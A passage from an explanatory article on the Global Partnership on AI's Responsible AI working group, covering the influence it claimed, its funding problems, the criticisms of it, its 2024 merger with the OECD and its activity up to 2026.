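The project's claims about its influence became bolder over time. In July 2023, Knott and colleagues wrote only that Parliament's amendment "appears to make reference to the kind of detection mechanisms" they wanted. By October, they said Parliament had "made some reference to our proposal", though the only evidence they cited was the amendment. In 2024, they called the proposal "influential in shaping" new measures in the EU and the United States, but shared the credit with "some allied efforts".

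That qualification is missing from the archive on the OECD's site, where GPAI describes the project's work in 2023 as "influential" in shaping both the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort on AI rules. GPAI doesn't identify which provisions the work influenced. The authors' 2024 claim was about policymakers in the EU and the United States and did not mention the G7, so the Hiroshima part of GPAI's statement is self-reported and has little evidence to support it.

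The American claim is more detailed. Bengio and Russell testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on AI in 2023, alongside Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Knott and colleagues, much of the discussion was about identifying AI-generated content. President Biden's executive order on AI followed that October. It directed the Commerce Department to report on ways to label and detect such content and to develop guidance. It also called for advice to federal agencies on labelling the output of their own AI systems.

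The hearing shows that two of the report's authors had access to legislators, but both men were well known in their own right, and the committee had reasons to invite them that were unrelated to GPAI. The White House also had another source for the idea, since several large AI companies had already promised it that they would watermark AI-generated audio and images. The order imposed no legal duty on companies to provide detectors, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so any effect the project had on American policy through the order was short-lived.

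### The last reports, 2024

The working group's final reports came out in November 2024, after the merger and without the approval of GPAI's members. One describes how the Social Media Governance project continued a pilot on the software that platforms use to block or demote harmful posts. Companies usually train this software on private examples. The project instead had volunteers label political hate speech from two Indian elections, so that people outside the companies could see what the software was learning to treat as harmful.

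The gender equality project began by reviewing published research and existing initiatives and interviewing people from marginalised groups. In 2023 it called for more attention to women and marginalised communities at every stage of an AI system's life. The team turned this into public policy recommendations in its 2024 report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. It also wrote a guide to implementing them, and published both documents in English, French and Spanish.

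The project on public algorithms covered software that governments use, for example to assess benefit applications. Authorities can be transparent about it reactively, by answering requests for information, or proactively, by publishing a register of the algorithms they use. Experts from the responsible AI and data governance groups first surveyed these instruments, then studied public registers in Chile, the EU and the United Kingdom. *Responsible AI Working Group*, on the OECD's site, summarises their recommendations, which include decision trees and benchmarks to help a government choose between instruments, taking into account what each one costs and who would use it.

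A government that used these practical tools could say so when explaining its choice, which makes the advice easier to trace than a general call for openness. The registers in Chile, the EU and the United Kingdom existed before the experts studied them, so GPAI was learning from governments in those cases, and the registers are not evidence that governments adopted its advice.

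## Criticisms and the merger with the OECD, 2022–2026

Critics argue that before the 2024 merger, GPAI was slow and short of money, and that other bodies overshadowed it.

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Wyckoff's Brookings retrospective of September 2024. Wyckoff was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation and oversaw the development of its working party on AI (Brookings, *Andrew Wyckoff*). He retired in July 2023, a year before the merger that he welcomed (OECD, *Andrew Wyckoff*). He knew GPAI's host organisation from the inside, but his praise for the OECD's record on AI is partly praise for his own work. Documents from GPAI and its Montreal centre, both of which had every reason to defend GPAI, support some of his points and weaken one.

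### Three years for a project

A typical project in the working group took three years to go from defining a problem to practical use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a project begun in response would have reached practical use in 2025. The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) shows that it was December 2023 before GPAI's members chose a third support centre, in Tokyo, to help with work on generative AI.

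Sophie Fallaha, the executive director of CEIMIA in Montreal, acknowledged in its *Rapport d'activités* (2025) that technology often moves faster than policy and regulation, and that the difficulty of reconciling the two had been "palpable" from the first day.

The data catalogue that the climate report recommended in 2021 took even longer than three years. By 2025, CEIMIA and the Centre for AI & Climate had launched Weave, an open platform for electricity data that appears to have come from their Net Zero Data Space project. CEIMIA reports that Weave holds more than two billion rows of smart-meter data from over two million British homes, that people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data, and that a hackathon at the British prime minister's office used it. The data are still only British, so Weave is not yet the international catalogue that the report proposed, but it is a working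 service that the British government paid for.

The experts could also work quickly. Knott and Pedreschi's team published its proposal on detecting AI-generated content eight months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The team already existed and was drafting a legal requirement rather than building a tool. The three-year cycle was a bigger handicap for projects that needed partners, data and software.

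### Who paid

Wyckoff traces GPAI's financial trouble to its centres in Montreal and Paris. Governments can readily fund an international organisation such as the OECD, but he considers it "nearly impossible" for them to give money to another government, and he sees paying either centre as doing that. Countries had also joined GPAI expecting their contributions to be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The uncertainty over funding led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

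Canada's federal government promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years, on top of C$5 million from Quebec, according to the Government of Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*. The federal grants register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists an agreement worth C$8.8 million for 2020 to 2025. The recipient is Montréal International, which also received Quebec's grant, rather than the centre itself, CEIMIA. The agreement's stated purpose is to help set up a new international AI organisation in the city, which suggests that this is the promised federal money.

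The full C$15 million is worth about US$11 million, less than half of Wyckoff's five-year minimum, but it paid for only one part of GPAI. France funded the Paris centre, and by 2024 members were contributing €54,000 each to the Secretariat, or about €1.6 million a year if all 29 paid. GPAI's total income may therefore have been closer to Wyckoff's minimum than Canada's funding alone was. But the money was spread across separate budgets, and no single body could move it to the most urgent project.

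Foreign governments did support work at the Montreal centre, a non-profit organisation and not a government department. CEIMIA put C$3.5 million of seed money into 28 projects, an average of C$125,000 each, and reported more than C$7.7 million in additional funding or partnerships by March 2024. Its list of these contributions includes C$5.4 million from Britain and C$1.5 million from Singapore. It is unclear how much of this passed through CEIMIA's own accounts, but the list weakens Wyckoff's claim that such payments were nearly impossible.

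Little of the British and Singaporean money went to the responsible AI group's work. Most of it paid for work on data justice, data trusts and privacy-enhancing technologies, which were all the data governance group's subjects. The exception was C$2.1 million over three years from Britain for the net-zero database, apparently the same grant as the £1.2 million that CEIMIA reports for Weave. Governments were willing to pay for particular tools, but that funding did not give the working group a dependable budget for its reports.

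Ministers meeting in Tokyo in 2022 welcomed a pooled fund, which might have spread the cost among more members. The plan for the 2024 merger does not mention the fund. Under that plan, each centre still relies on its own government, though individual projects may receive outside support.

No official evaluation shows whether Canada's money was well spent. The federal innovation ministry, ISED, has evaluated its funding of other AI and research bodies but lists no evaluation of the Montreal centre, CEIMIA. ISED's plan (2024) requires it to regularly evaluate grant programmes that cost C$5 million or more a year, but CEIMIA received less than that. CEIMIA's federal money came through the development agency for Quebec's regions, which appears to have published no evaluation either. The remaining evidence is CEIMIA's own count of more than 60 organisations that have tested or adopted its projects'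 results since 2021. That figure combines trials with adoption and does not separate governments from companies or universities.

### What other bodies produced

The OECD's own expert network, ONE AI, competed most directly with GPAI. According to Wyckoff, it helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, a project to track incidents in which AI causes harm, and a toolkit for problems such as bias in training data. The definition has had the clearest influence. The EU based its AI Act's definition closely on the OECD's, and officials start from that wording when deciding which systems the Act covers. Nothing the working group wrote has a comparable place in law.

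Governments addressed the most advanced AI systems through other initiatives. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on their risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing these risks. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, whose staff tested some companies' models before release, which GPAI's experts never had the access to do.

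The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, the working group's first co-chair. Governments nominated a panel to advise him, and his team assessed the published research without recommending policies. This arrangement was closer than GPAI ever was to the panel that Canada and France had planned in 2018, which was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

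The best evidence against these criticisms is the growth in GPAI's membership, which rose from 15 to 29 in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Wyckoff himself calls this growth GPAI's "most demonstrable success". The G7 also treated GPAI as a partner. In their statement of 30 October 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to develop the Hiroshima framework, including joint projects, in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD.

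The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, argues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the AI summits lack a central secretariat and keep civil society and academics away from governments' decisions. GPAI, by contrast, had a secretariat and gave its experts permanent places.

A wide membership gave the working group's reports a larger potential audience, but it does not show that anyone used them. Alan Paic, who defended GPAI at a UN internet governance forum in October 2023, stressed the need for international cooperation on responsible AI. Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a machine-generated summary of the session, also says that "some countries" had incorporated GPAI's guidelines into legislation. This claim is self-reported and too vague to check, though it cannot refer to the final AI Act, which the EU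 had not yet adopted.

### Advice or tools

Wyckoff thinks GPAI's most basic problem was a disagreement about its purpose. Experts joined believing they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy should be left to officials with formal mandates who met at places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out policies that governments had already agreed. He says this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

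Joanna Shields, who chaired the MEG for its first two years, defended the opposite view in the experts' 2022 annual report. She wrote that GPAI's role was to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for AI, and that its knowledge should help to shape policy. She told members, "We need to trust [the experts], listen to them". The experts' main request that year was for GPAI to strengthen their relationship with governments. Shields was proud of GPAI and had no reason to help its critics, so her appeal is good evidence that the disagreement existed.

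At the Tokyo summit, ministers took a position closer to the American one. According to the text in the French trade publication ActuIA, they noted that the OECD's new working group on AI governance "complements the project-based approach" of GPAI. The OECD would handle policy and GPAI would run projects.

This disagreement helps to explain the other complaints. Governments that wanted tools had little reason to pay for policy advice, and those that wanted policy advice could get it from the OECD. But the working group's record does not show that tools were always the better choice. Weave, a tool, attracted government money. The Social Media Governance project offered the kind of policy advice that some members did not want, yet it has the group's strongest claim to have influenced legislation.

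### How the merger happened

The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring agreement between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD would host GPAI's Secretariat until December 2023. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), the plan for the merger, records that members negotiated over a replacement during 2023 but failed to agree. They extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

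A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May. On 7 March it offered GPAI's Executive Council two options. Members could keep the existing structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body the same day.

It approved a detailed proposal on 4 June, on condition that the text clarified the role of the Expert Support Centres. One member then asked for further assurances about equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. On 3 and 4 July, ministers meeting in New Delhi announced the integrated partnership in the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (2024). In the same text they recalled their promise of the previous December to strengthen GPAI's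 "unique and independent identity".

The new body brought together all GPAI and OECD members on an equal footing, including six countries outside the OECD. For the experts, the most important change was in who controls reports published under GPAI's name.

| | Before the merger | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts a GPAI report | The experts, with their support centres | The OECD Secretariat, in consultation with the experts |
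| Who approves it | The experts who led the project | All members, by consensus |
| Experts' formal role | A majority of non-government seats on the Steering Committee in 2021 | Seats on a Steering Group that takes no decisions, and observer status in the Plenary |
| Annual contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not already fund the OECD's core budget |

The Plenary, a meeting of officials from every member, now approves GPAI reports. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a report. Publishing the 2023 detection proposal under GPAI's name today would require the consent of the United States, where many of the companies it would bind are based.

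Members' approval also has an advantage, since governments cannot easily disown a report they have approved. Wyckoff expects the merger to give GPAI's work a direct route into the OECD's recommendations to governments.

Experts can still publish without members' approval, but only under a separate "affiliated" brand with its own logo. They must tell members about a proposed project through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. The merger gave the Secretariat a steadier income, but it left the experts' independent projects dependent on national money because the partnership's budget does not pay for them.

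### GPAI since the merger

Ministers met again in Belgrade in December 2024. In GPAI's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they confirmed that the merged body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They promised more analysis of subjects including gender equality and AI's environmental impact. The working group had studied both, but the ministers named none of its reports. They also agreed to meet in Bratislava in 2025, but the OECD's list of GPAI declarations contains none from after the Belgrade meeting.

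The working group no longer exists as a separate body. The merger plan combined the MEG with the OECD's expert network into a single community, which has more than 500 members. CEIMIA has since concentrated on affiliated projects that extend the work of the responsible AI and data governance groups. It runs them with the centres in Paris and Tokyo in four stages: an ideas workshop, research, practical use and training. The working group's Scaling Responsible AI Solutions project, which mentors start-ups and developers, has continued and now has an African branch.

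GPAI has played a supporting role at the recent AI summits. The Belgrade ministers looked forward to contributing to the Paris summit of February 2025, and CEIMIA took part in it. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew delegates from over 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in its *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that 91 countries endorsed the summit's declaration.

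GPAI's Council met alongside that summit on 20 February. OECD (2026) listed the session as closed to the public. The Council's co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, issued a summary instead of a declaration. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU.

Ministers' priorities at the meeting show how far GPAI's work has moved towards that of its former rivals. According to GPAI's summary, they included wider use of the framework through which companies report on the Hiroshima code of conduct, better tracking of national AI policies, analysis of AI agents, and a policy toolkit for countries outside GPAI. The three centres gave an update on their own pilot projects.

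That May, CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, announced another workshop to design tools for the responsible governance of AI (*Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Projects from the workshop can go ahead under the affiliated brand without members' approval, as long as their funding comes from outside the partnership's budget.
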